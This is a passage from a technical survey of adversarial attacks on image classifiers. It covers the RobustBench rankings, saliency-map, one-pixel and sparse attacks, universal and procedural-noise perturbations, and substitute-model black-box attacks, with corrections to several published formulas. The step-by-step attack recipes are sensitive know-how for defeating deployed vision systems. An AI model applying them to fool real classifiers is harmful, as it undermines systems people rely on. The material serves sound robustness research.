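Most published comparisons now come from the public *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard, which ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its best-known ranking is for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, or 8 grey levels, and a white-box attacker who may cause any wrong label. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks in this ranking, 20 in the ranking for CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5, and 30 in the ranking for ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 4/255.

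As of June 2026, the first place for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 belonged to a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), according to the ranks listed in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Its robust accuracy is about 74%. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives figures for several lower entries from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
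|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Gowal 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi 2021, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 64.58% |
| Xu 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69% | 63.89% |

This is a large improvement on the 2017 network's 44%. But even the best network misclassifies about a quarter of small pictures from ten classes under a change of at most 8 grey levels, and these accuracy figures are only upper bounds.

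### Current searches for the smallest change

Minimum-norm attacks have become much faster since 2016. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which alternates between two steps. One moves the perturbation along the gradient of the loss to find a wrong label within the current size limit, and the other lowers the limit whenever the picture is already adversarial. The limit therefore approaches the distance to the decision boundary in a single run, without a separate search over c.

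Claims that a new attack is the best call for caution, because researchers often compare attacks using different networks, software and limits on computation. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and limited the number of forward and backward passes each could use. Only a few attacks consistently outperformed the rest. Different implementations of the same attack could give quite different results, and the team found five bugs in the code of some attacks.

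*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) built on this work by combining minimum-norm attacks. Its seven attacks include Fast Minimum-Norm and a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, but not DeepFool or the original Carlini–Wagner attack. For each image, it keeps the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks finds. Plotting robust accuracy against ε then gives a curve instead of a single number.

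They score an attack by how close its curve comes to the best curve that the whole pool can produce, with 100% as a perfect match. On 13 networks not used to choose the combination, and with 12,000 passes per picture, the combination equalled or beat AutoAttack on 12 networks for L2 and on 10 for L∞. The L∞ scores were close, at 98.3% to 99.7% for AutoAttack and 99.1% to 99.9% for the combination. For L2, AutoAttack's lowest score was 93.7%, and the combination's was 98.4%. AutoAttack doesn't return a smallest perturbation, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve from ten limits, which adds some error. Because the true minimum is unknown, a score of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better.

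Their larger objection is to ranking defences at a single limit, ε. When they varied ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking. The shifts in the L∞ ranking must come mostly from limits below the standard one, because they saw only one pair of networks' curves cross above it. The RobustBench order therefore stays fairly stable when L∞ changes to the image are larger than the benchmark allows, but it's a poor guide to which network best resists very small changes.

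## Changing only a few pixels

The attacks described so far can change every pixel, but only slightly. Under an L0 limit, ‖r‖₀ ≤ k, an attacker can change at most k pixels but can give each of them any colour.

The attacker now has to choose which pixels to change as well as their new values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them. The permitted pictures also no longer form a solid region around the original. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) illustrates this with a picture of three grey pixels. Changing one pixel moves the picture along one of three lines, and changing two moves it within one of three planes.

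The set of changes that alter at most k pixels is not convex. If the limit is one pixel, for example, darkening pixel A is permitted and so is darkening pixel B, but the change halfway between them alters both pixels and breaks the limit. Zhong and Liu (2024) explain in *Sparse-PGD* that ordinary projected gradient descent therefore works poorly, because it tends to get stuck when it reduces the change to k pixels after each step.

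An L0 limit keeps the subject of the picture recognisable, but the altered pixels may still be plainly visible. According to *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021), people can usually detect even a single changed pixel as an artefact.

### The saliency-map method

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used the Jacobian, a table of derivatives, to choose which pixels to change. Its entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score of class j changes as pixel i gets brighter. For an MNIST digit the table has 784 × 10 entries, one for each pair of pixel and class, whereas an input gradient contains the derivatives of only one score or the loss.

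For a target class t, each pixel has two relevant numbers:

α = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ and β = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j ≠ t

A useful pixel raises the target's score (α > 0) and lowers the other scores in total (β < 0). Its saliency is α|β|, and a pixel that fails either condition has zero saliency. Papernot and colleagues took the scores from the layer before the softmax, where the derivatives are less extreme. The second condition is needed because these raw scores can all rise together. Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so β would equal −α and the condition would be redundant.

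Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the method searches for pairs. Suppose one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a saliency of about 26.6.

The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current picture.
2. Find the pair of unused pixels with the highest saliency.
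3. Set both pixels to 1, which is full white, and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network returns the target label or the attack has reached its pixel limit.

The limit was 14.5% of the pixels, or 56 rounds. The search never reverses a choice, so it can use more pixels than necessary.

Papernot and colleagues attacked 30,000 images of digits, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong digits, and succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. The successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. In a smaller set of attempts that turned pixels black instead of white, only 64.7% succeeded.

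Papernot and colleagues also showed digits to 349 people online. Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more. The researchers conclude that people can't perceive the perturbation, but they had asked participants only whether the picture was a digit and, if so, which one. White specks on a black background are easy to see. The squared differences between neighbouring pixels were always larger in the altered digits, so a simple program could have detected them.

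An attack can succeed by changing fewer than 32 pixels. The optimiser in *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained $\ell_0$-sparse optimization problems* (2025) needed about 11 on average for 100 MNIST digits, although on a different network. Carlini and Wagner also built a few-pixel version of their attack, which repeatedly rules out changes to the pixels that contribute least. The saliency-map method is hard to apply to photographs because it has to compare pairs of pixel values again in every round. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion.

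### The one-pixel attack

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, tried changing one randomly chosen pixel. On small pictures, a few attempts often produced a wrong label, while high-resolution pictures needed about 50 random pixels changed at once. Some of these changes went outside the valid range of pixel values. A more careful local search made smaller changes to about 0.5% of the pixels in an ImageNet picture.

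Su and colleagues limited themselves to changing one pixel to a valid colour. They described each possible change by five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its new red, green and blue values. A CIFAR-10 picture allows about 17 billion such changes. They searched these changes using differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations.

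The population starts with 400 candidates at random positions and with random colours. In each generation, the attack produces 400 children, each from three randomly chosen candidates a, b and c:

child = a + 0.5(b − c)

The published formula has b + c, which looks like a mistake, since differential evolution is named for the difference, b − c. For example, if a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), b = (20, 16, 250, 10, 100) and c = (14, 8, 150, 30, 60), the child a + 0.5(b − c) is (13, 16, 250, 30, 110), which changes the pixel at (13, 16) to a strong red.

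The attack applies each child to the picture and reads the network's confidences. A child replaces the parent with the same index in the population only if it produces a higher confidence in the target class or, in the ImageNet attack, a lower confidence in the correct class. Because a child competes only with that parent, the population can keep candidates in different parts of the picture. The search runs for at most 100 generations but can end sooner, for example when the target class's confidence passes 50% in the first CIFAR-10 experiment.

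The attacker needs only the network's output confidences, not its gradients or weights, but the attack takes many evaluations, averaging 12,400 to 25,600 per adversarial picture. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* describes a later method that often needs about a tenth as many queries as other attacks.

The table shows the share of pictures for which changing one pixel was enough to produce any wrong label. One pixel is 0.098% of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.002% of an ImageNet picture at the size used here.

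| Pictures | Network | Success | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | All-convolutional | 68.71% | 79.40% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Network in Network | 72.85% | 75.02% |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | VGG16 | 63.53% | 65.25% |
| Original CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | All-convolutional | 22.60% | 56.57% |
| Original CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Network in Network | 35.20% | 60.08% |
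| Original CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | VGG16 | 31.40% | 53.58% |
| ImageNet, 227 × 227 | AlexNet | 16.04% | 22.91% |

The high figures come from a test set that the competition website Kaggle had modified, partly by blurring and rotating pictures and adding bad pixels. The experiment also included pictures that the networks already misclassified, but these made up only 12% to 15% of the set, so they can't account for the whole difference from the original CIFAR-10. Su and colleagues suggest that the attack was easier because the networks were less accurate and less confident on the Kaggle pictures. The original test set, where they attacked only correctly classified pictures, is the better measure. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes a success rate of 70.97%, which is close to the Kaggle results and about two to three times the rates on the original set.

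The ImageNet result comes from 150 photographs, of which about 24 received a wrong label. The average confidence of 23% means the network had become unsure rather than confidently wrong. But there were 50 times as many possible changes as on CIFAR-10 and the search was not any longer, so a longer search might have succeeded more often. When *Pixle* (2022) compared attacks, differential evolution with five pixels misled a ResNet-50 on 47.7% of ImageNet pictures.

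*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies from 2017 to 2026. Most attacks still relied on differential evolution, and many experiments used only small, simple datasets.

### Dependence on a single pixel

A successful one-pixel attack shows that setting one pixel to an extreme colour can change a network's label, but not that the network based its original label on that pixel.

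The experiments with random changes suggest that success often doesn't depend on changing one particular pixel, since vulnerable pixels were common in two of the three networks. On the Kaggle pictures, random search succeeded for 49.70% of pictures on the all-convolutional network and 41.72% on Network in Network, but only 15.57% on VGG16. Su and colleagues describe 100 random attempts per picture but also state that both searches used 80,000 evaluations, so it is unclear how much of differential evolution's higher success rate comes from the method itself rather than from more attempts.

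*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reports that when changing one pixel fools a network, changing a nearby pixel tends to work too. The weakness therefore seems to lie in receptive fields, the patches of an image that feed into each unit of a convolutional network. An extreme colour anywhere in a sensitive patch can disturb the units that respond to it.

Su and colleagues also suggest that their results make the linear explanation unnecessary. But that explanation concerns changes too small to matter individually, and the change to this one pixel is large. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the attack moved each of the pixel's colour values by 123 to 145 grey levels on average. The change therefore has an L2 length of at least 0.84, about five times what the Carlini–Wagner attack needed for the easiest target on CIFAR-10.

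On the original CIFAR-10, 65% to 77% of correctly classified pictures resisted the one-pixel attack. Digits are even more resistant. An exhaustive search in *AESOP* (2023) found a one-pixel error rate of 2.16% for an MNIST network whose ordinary error rate was 0.22%.

### Sparse attacks since 2020

Newer attacks allow somewhat more pixels and succeed far more often. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses a random search that needs no gradient. It keeps a set of k changed pixels, swaps some of them for others with random extreme colours, and accepts the swap only if it improves the attack's loss. The method outperformed even the white-box attacks of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

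Zhong and Liu made gradients more useful by splitting the perturbation into two parts:

r = p ⊙ m

Here p holds a colour change for every pixel, m is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The attack updates p with gradient-sign steps. It also keeps a continuous score for each pixel, adjusts these scores along the gradient, and sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores. If the mask stays the same for three rounds and the attack hasn't succeeded, it resets the scores to random values. Sparse-AutoAttack, the current standard test, runs two versions of this method together with Sparse-RS.

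A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a pixel's colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 between the predicted and actual effect of changing one more pixel on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attack. On an ordinary network, the correlation was slightly negative. The sign of the gradient was a better guide to colour. Setting each of a pixel's three colour values to 0 or 1 gives eight extreme colours. On the nine networks, the colour suggested by the gradient was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

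The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), therefore uses the gradient to propose swaps but accepts them only if they improve the loss. The table gives robust accuracy against Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS combined, where a picture counts as misclassified if either attack succeeds.

| Network and training | Pixels changed | Share of the picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ordinary | 5 | 0.5% | 5.0% |
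| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ordinary | 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, against L∞ attacks | 20 | 2% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, against sparse attacks | 20 | 2% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary | 20 | 0.04% | 15.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary | 50 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12, against L∞ attacks | 50 | 0.1% | 23.4% |

Fooling a classifier takes more altered pixels on ImageNet pictures than on CIFAR-10 pictures, but a much smaller share of the total. Changing one pixel in a thousand is enough to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify almost every ImageNet picture.

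Training against small changes to every pixel gives little protection against attacks that change only a few. The five CIFAR-10 networks trained this way kept a robust accuracy of only 2.6% to 7.4% when attackers could change 20 pixels. Training on sparse attacks works better, but it can also make the attack used in training miss adversarial examples that other attacks find. The most resistant ResNet-18 kept at least 80% accuracy against either version of Zhong and Liu's gradient attack, which it had trained on, but only 61.4% against Sparse-RS. A test using only gradient attacks would have overstated its robustness, as with networks trained on one-step examples.

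Proving that no few-pixel attack exists is much harder than finding one. An MNIST digit has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) explains how a verifier can avoid checking them one by one by proving, for each of a collection of larger pixel sets, that no change to the set can alter the label. The larger sets are chosen so that every group of five pixels falls inside at least one. Even so, an earlier verifier of this kind, Calzone, often failed to finish a five-pixel proof within five hours. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, made the leading verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, in tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

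## Perturbations that carry over to other images and other networks

Most of the attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each picture, using the weights or outputs of the network under attack. An attacker can sometimes avoid this work by adding one fixed pattern to many pictures. The attacker can also alter a picture to fool one network and then show it to another.

### One pattern for many pictures

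Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single array v that changes the label of most photographs. It has to meet two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of pictures x

The constant ξ limits the size of v, and δ is the share of pictures that may keep their label. The algorithm builds v from a set of sample pictures:

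1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next picture xᵢ. If its label has already changed, go on to the following picture.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation Δvᵢ that takes xᵢ + v across the decision boundary.
4. Add Δvᵢ to v, then bring the sum back within the limit ξ.
5. After the last picture, count the labels that v changes. Stop if their share has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise go through the set again.

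Step 4 is the same projection as in projected gradient descent. An update that makes the perturbation work on one image can stop it from working on an earlier one, so the algorithm usually needs several passes.

The table gives the share of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures whose label changed. The sample set contained 10,000 training pictures, about ten per class.

| Network | L∞ limit of 10 grey levels | L2 limit of 2,000 |
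|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

These figures count every photograph whose label changes, even if the change corrects a mistake, so they are not error rates. The figures for the sample pictures were within 2.4 percentage points of those for the validation pictures, so v works about as well on photographs that were not used to build it.

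A weaker pattern can be computed from far fewer pictures. When v was computed from 500 pictures, half as many as there are classes, it still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, about 2,000 pictures are enough to change half of the labels.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the patterns quasi-imperceptible, but they support this with example pictures, not a test with viewers. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, an L2 norm of 2,000 is about 4% of the norm of an average photograph, equivalent to changing each pixel value by about 5 grey levels. DeepFool, which computes a new perturbation for each picture, needed only 0.27% on CaffeNet. A pattern that has to work on most pictures is therefore about 15 times as large.

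A network has many such patterns. Shuffling the sample pictures in five different ways gave five patterns for GoogLeNet, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Many of the altered photographs received one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm doesn't target any particular label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of pixel space.

Training on universal perturbations made VGG-F only a little more robust to them. The network was trained for five more epochs, with one of ten precomputed perturbations added to half of the images. A new perturbation computed against the retrained network changed 76.2% of the labels, compared with 93.7% before. Repeating the procedure raised this to 80.0%.

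### Why one pattern can work on most pictures

Random noise with an L2 size of 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation. Noise would have to be about ten times as large to change the label of a typical photograph. If the decision boundaries near different photographs faced in unrelated directions, no fixed pattern could do much better than noise, because a step towards one boundary would be a random step relative to the others.

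To look for a common direction, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation for each of many photographs. Such a perturbation points straight at the nearest boundary. They scaled each one to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns line up along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values for CaffeNet fell off quickly compared with those for random columns, so a small number of directions accounts for most of the CaffeNet columns.

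They then drew a random vector from the space spanned by the 100 strongest directions, scaled it to a length of 2,000, and added it to photographs not used to find those directions. This changed nearly 38% of the labels, so a random vector from these 100 dimensions was almost four times as effective as one from the full space of about 150,000. The algorithm does even better because it searches for a good vector within the smaller space.

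The result partly supports a 2014 prediction by Goodfellow and colleagues. They argued that a perturbation's direction matters more than the point it starts from, so the same perturbation should work on different pictures. The best direction varies from picture to picture in the ImageNet networks, unlike in a linear classifier with two classes, but the directions overlap enough for a single, larger perturbation to work on most pictures.

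### Patterns from computer graphics

Universal perturbations often look like regular textures. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) therefore tried using textures from computer graphics as perturbations, since these can be generated from a few parameters without any knowledge of the network (*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*).

One of them, Perlin noise, has been a standard way to draw natural-looking surfaces in films. It assigns a random slope to each point of a grid and blends the slopes smoothly to give a value p(x, y) everywhere in between. The version in this experiment adds up Ω copies, each twice as fine as the one before, and passes the sum through a sine function:

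S(x, y) = Σ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λₓ, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λᵧ), summed over n = 1 to Ω

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ S(x, y))

The wavelengths λₓ and λᵧ stretch the pattern horizontally and vertically. The sine turns smooth variations into bands, and a larger φ makes the bands narrower.

Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch at random positions. The patch is

g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) cos((2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω))

The exponential makes the stripes fade with distance from the centre, at a rate that σ controls. The stripes have spacing λ and angle ω. A fourth parameter sets how many orientations the pattern mixes.

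Co and colleagues generated 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor noise patterns with random parameters and added them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ limit of 16 grey levels. They compared these with 10,000 random noise patterns that moved every value up or down by the full 16 levels. On Inception v3, the median error rate was 57.7% for Perlin patterns, 49.1% for Gabor patterns and 27.0% for random patterns. These rates include the 22.3% of photographs that the network misclassified without any change, so the median random pattern added about 5 percentage points and the median Perlin pattern about 35.

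The next table shows results for a single Perlin pattern on five networks. Its last two columns count a photograph as misclassified if any of the patterns causes an error.

| Network | No change | One Perlin pattern | Any Perlin pattern | Any random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 98.3% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 96.3% | 55.7% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 93.6% | 46.8% |
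| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 87.0% | 38.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 79.4% | 37.5% |

The last network had trained on one-step perturbations made on other networks, the defence that Tramèr and colleagues proposed. This training reduced the Perlin pattern's damage from 38 points to 26, a modest gain against a pattern that uses no gradient. When Co and colleagues chose the pattern's parameters with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier results to decide what to try next, successful attacks took fewer than ten queries on average.

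They suggest that the patterns disturb the simple features detected by a network's early layers, where image networks tend to learn filters that look like Gabor patches. The labels fit this idea. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, no single wrong label covered more than 10% of the photographs, as one would expect if the patterns disrupt recognition in general rather than resemble a particular object. There were exceptions, such as a Gabor pattern that caused 37.8% of the photographs it affected to be labelled "window screen". The evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't measure what happened inside the early layers.

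The limit of 16 grey levels is also higher than the limit of 10 for the universal perturbations. Co and colleagues acknowledge that broad bands are easier to see than fine ones of the same L∞ size.

### From one network to another in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that images altered for one network mislead others. They tested the digits perturbed for each of their six MNIST classifiers on the other five. In the table below, each row shows the classifier for which they perturbed the digits, and each column shows the classifier they tested. The linear classifiers differ in weight decay.

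| Built for | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | 100 units | 200 units | Auto-encoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.0001 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Linear, 0.01 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Linear, 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
| 100 units | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
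| 200 units | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| No change | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0 |

The bottom row is needed to interpret the others. The linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay gets 21.2% of unaltered training digits wrong, so its error rate of 22.7% on perturbed digits is little evidence of transfer. Differences of one or two points mean little, since noise seems to improve two of the classifiers slightly.

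Larger perturbations transferred better. Those built for the most resistant linear classifier had an average distortion of 0.14 and caused errors on almost half of the digits in both networks with hidden layers. Those built for the least resistant linear classifier had an average distortion of 0.062 and caused errors on 2% and 3.9% of the digits. The perturbations differed in both size and the classifier they were built for, so the table can't separate the two effects.

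A second experiment came closer to separating them. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C both had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. All three got 2.0% or 2.1% of the test digits wrong. The researchers perturbed the test digits just enough to mislead one network, tried them on the other two, and then enlarged every perturbation to a distortion of 0.1. Each cell shows the error rate before and after enlargement.

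| Built for | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.062) | 100% | 26.2%, then 98% | 5.9%, then 43% |
| B (0.059) | 6.25%, then 96% | 100% | 5.1%, then 22% |
| C (0.058) | 8.2%, then 27% | 8.2%, then 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise (0.06) | 2.2%, then 2.6% | 2.6%, then 2.8% | 2.4%, then 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations barely transferred between networks trained on different digit images. The rate was 5.9%, only 3.5 points higher than with noise. After the perturbations were enlarged, it was 43%, while noise of the same size still had almost no effect. This would be expected if the networks' boundaries lie in similar directions but at slightly different distances. The smallest perturbation that makes A misclassify an image moves it just past A's boundary, but often not past C's.

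The published formula for the enlargement needs a correction. It replaces the altered digit x′ with

x + 0.1 (x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖₂

The formula gives the stated distortion of 0.1 only if ‖·‖₂ is the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is how the paper defines distortion elsewhere. If ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary L2 length, the new perturbation has a total length of 0.1. On 784 pixels that is a distortion of about 0.004, about 17 times smaller than the earlier 0.06. The paper also calls the change from 0.06 to 0.1 a 40% increase, but it is about 67%.

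Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. A's perturbations caused B to misclassify 26.2% of the digits, but B's caused A to misclassify only 6.25%, although the perturbations were almost the same size and both networks had trained on the same half of the data. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports the same asymmetry among current models that match images with text.

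### Do the networks share a linear direction?

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear explanation to account for transfer, proposing that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Such a classifier learns similar weights whichever part of the data it trains on, so the harmful directions are similar too. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, illustrates this with two logistic regressions whose weights look alike even though they were trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

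This hypothesis predicts that different classifiers should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by making adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and giving them to a softmax regression, which is linear, and a shallow RBF network, which is much less linear. On the examples that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax regression gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time.

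Part of this gap arises because the RBF network misclassified fewer of the digits. On digits that both classifiers in a pair got wrong, softmax regression matched the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Dividing the earlier pair of figures by these shows that the mistakes transferred to softmax regression about 65% of the time and to the RBF network about 29% of the time.

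The higher figures for the linear classifier support the hypothesis. But the RBF network, which was meant to be the non-linear contrast, also had a high rate of agreement, at 54.3%. Random labels would match 11% of the time, since there are nine wrong digits to choose from. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the RBF network also matched the softmax regression's mistakes 53.6% of the time, and conclude that it must have a strong linear component. A simpler explanation is that some digits look alike. A damaged 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0, and any classifier that has learned the shapes will tend to confuse the same pairs. The results fit both explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

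Results on ImageNet are less favourable. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between the input gradients of two networks was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. When two networks both misclassified a photograph altered for VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 43% of cases, with the highest figures for pairs of ResNets. These rates are far above chance, since there are 999 possible wrong labels, but well below the 84.6% on MNIST.

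Liu and colleagues conclude that the explanation based on aligned weights doesn't hold on ImageNet. Perturbations still transferred between networks, but only if they were large. Perturbations with an average distortion of about 1.2 to 1.6 grey levels misled the source network every time, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the photographs correctly. At about 23 grey levels, the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%, whereas Gaussian noise of that size left it at 67% to 86%.

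A weaker form of the linear explanation is consistent with both findings. Goodfellow and colleagues require only that a perturbation is large enough and points slightly along the second network's gradient. A distortion of 23 grey levels over 150,528 values has a length of about 8,900. With GoogLeNet's cosines of 0.01 to 0.02, the component along its own gradient has a length of between 90 and 180. Based on DeepFool's results, GoogLeNet's boundary is roughly 95 away from an average photograph. At 1.25 grey levels, the component along the gradient is only 5 to 10. This rough calculation predicts what happened, but it assumes that the gradient keeps its direction over a long distance. Liu and colleagues observed that the direction changes considerably.

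They also drew the five networks' decision boundaries on a plane through one photograph. The boundaries around the correct label lined up closely, but VGG-16 had a small hole inside its correct region that the other networks lacked. An adversarial image in that hole would fool only VGG-16.

The linear explanation accounts for larger perturbations transferring better, but the idea that all networks approximate the same linear classifier fits handwritten digits much better than photographs. It also doesn't explain which properties of the images give separately trained networks a common direction. A later account based on predictive features addresses this question.

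### Attacking through a substitute

Transfer lets an attacker target a network whose weights are secret. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who can submit pictures and see only the predicted label, without confidence scores or access to the training data. The attacker trains a substitute network to imitate those labels and makes the adversarial examples against the substitute.

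Training a substitute normally takes many labelled pictures. Papernot and colleagues began with a small set, used the target to label it, and trained a first substitute. They then made a copy of each picture, shifted it slightly in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, used the target to label the copies, and trained again. Each round doubled the set, so 100 digits became 6,400 after six rounds. Pictures of pure noise didn't work as training data, probably because they looked nothing like digits.

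Their first target was an MNIST classifier with 94.97% accuracy, trained automatically by the online service MetaMind. A substitute whose training started from 150 MNIST test digits reached only 81.2% accuracy. When the researchers used it to alter the test digits with the gradient-sign method at ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. A second substitute, whose training started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached 67.0% accuracy, and the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. A substitute therefore doesn't have to classify well to be useful, as long as its boundaries run in similar directions to the target's.

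They repeated the attack on classifiers trained through Amazon's and Google's services, this time with logistic regression as the substitute. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which makes the attack's success there less surprising.

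In all three cases the researchers had created the target themselves by uploading MNIST data, so they hadn't attacked a product that anyone was using. The step of 0.3 is also large, about 77 grey levels per pixel. Size alone doesn't explain the result, though, because Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gave Szegedy and colleagues' six classifiers error rates of only 3% to 23%.

The substitute's architecture seems to make a moderate difference in Papernot and colleagues' results, although they say it makes little. At ε = 0.4, examples produced with a substitute that had the target's architecture misled the target 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 66% for eight other designs. Leaving out the convolutional layers led to the largest drop.

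Substitutes also exposed defences that only hide the gradient. The gradient-sign method, which had failed on distilled networks, succeeded with gradients from an undistilled substitute. The researchers also trained a network on gradient-sign examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. Examples made with the network's own gradient produced an error rate of 10.12%, while those made with the substitute's gradient produced 38.54%. When they trained with ε = 0.3 instead, the substitute's examples misled the network only 1.31% of the time, but this was a one-step attack, so the result is weak evidence of resistance to repeated steps.

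### Choosing the wrong label in advance

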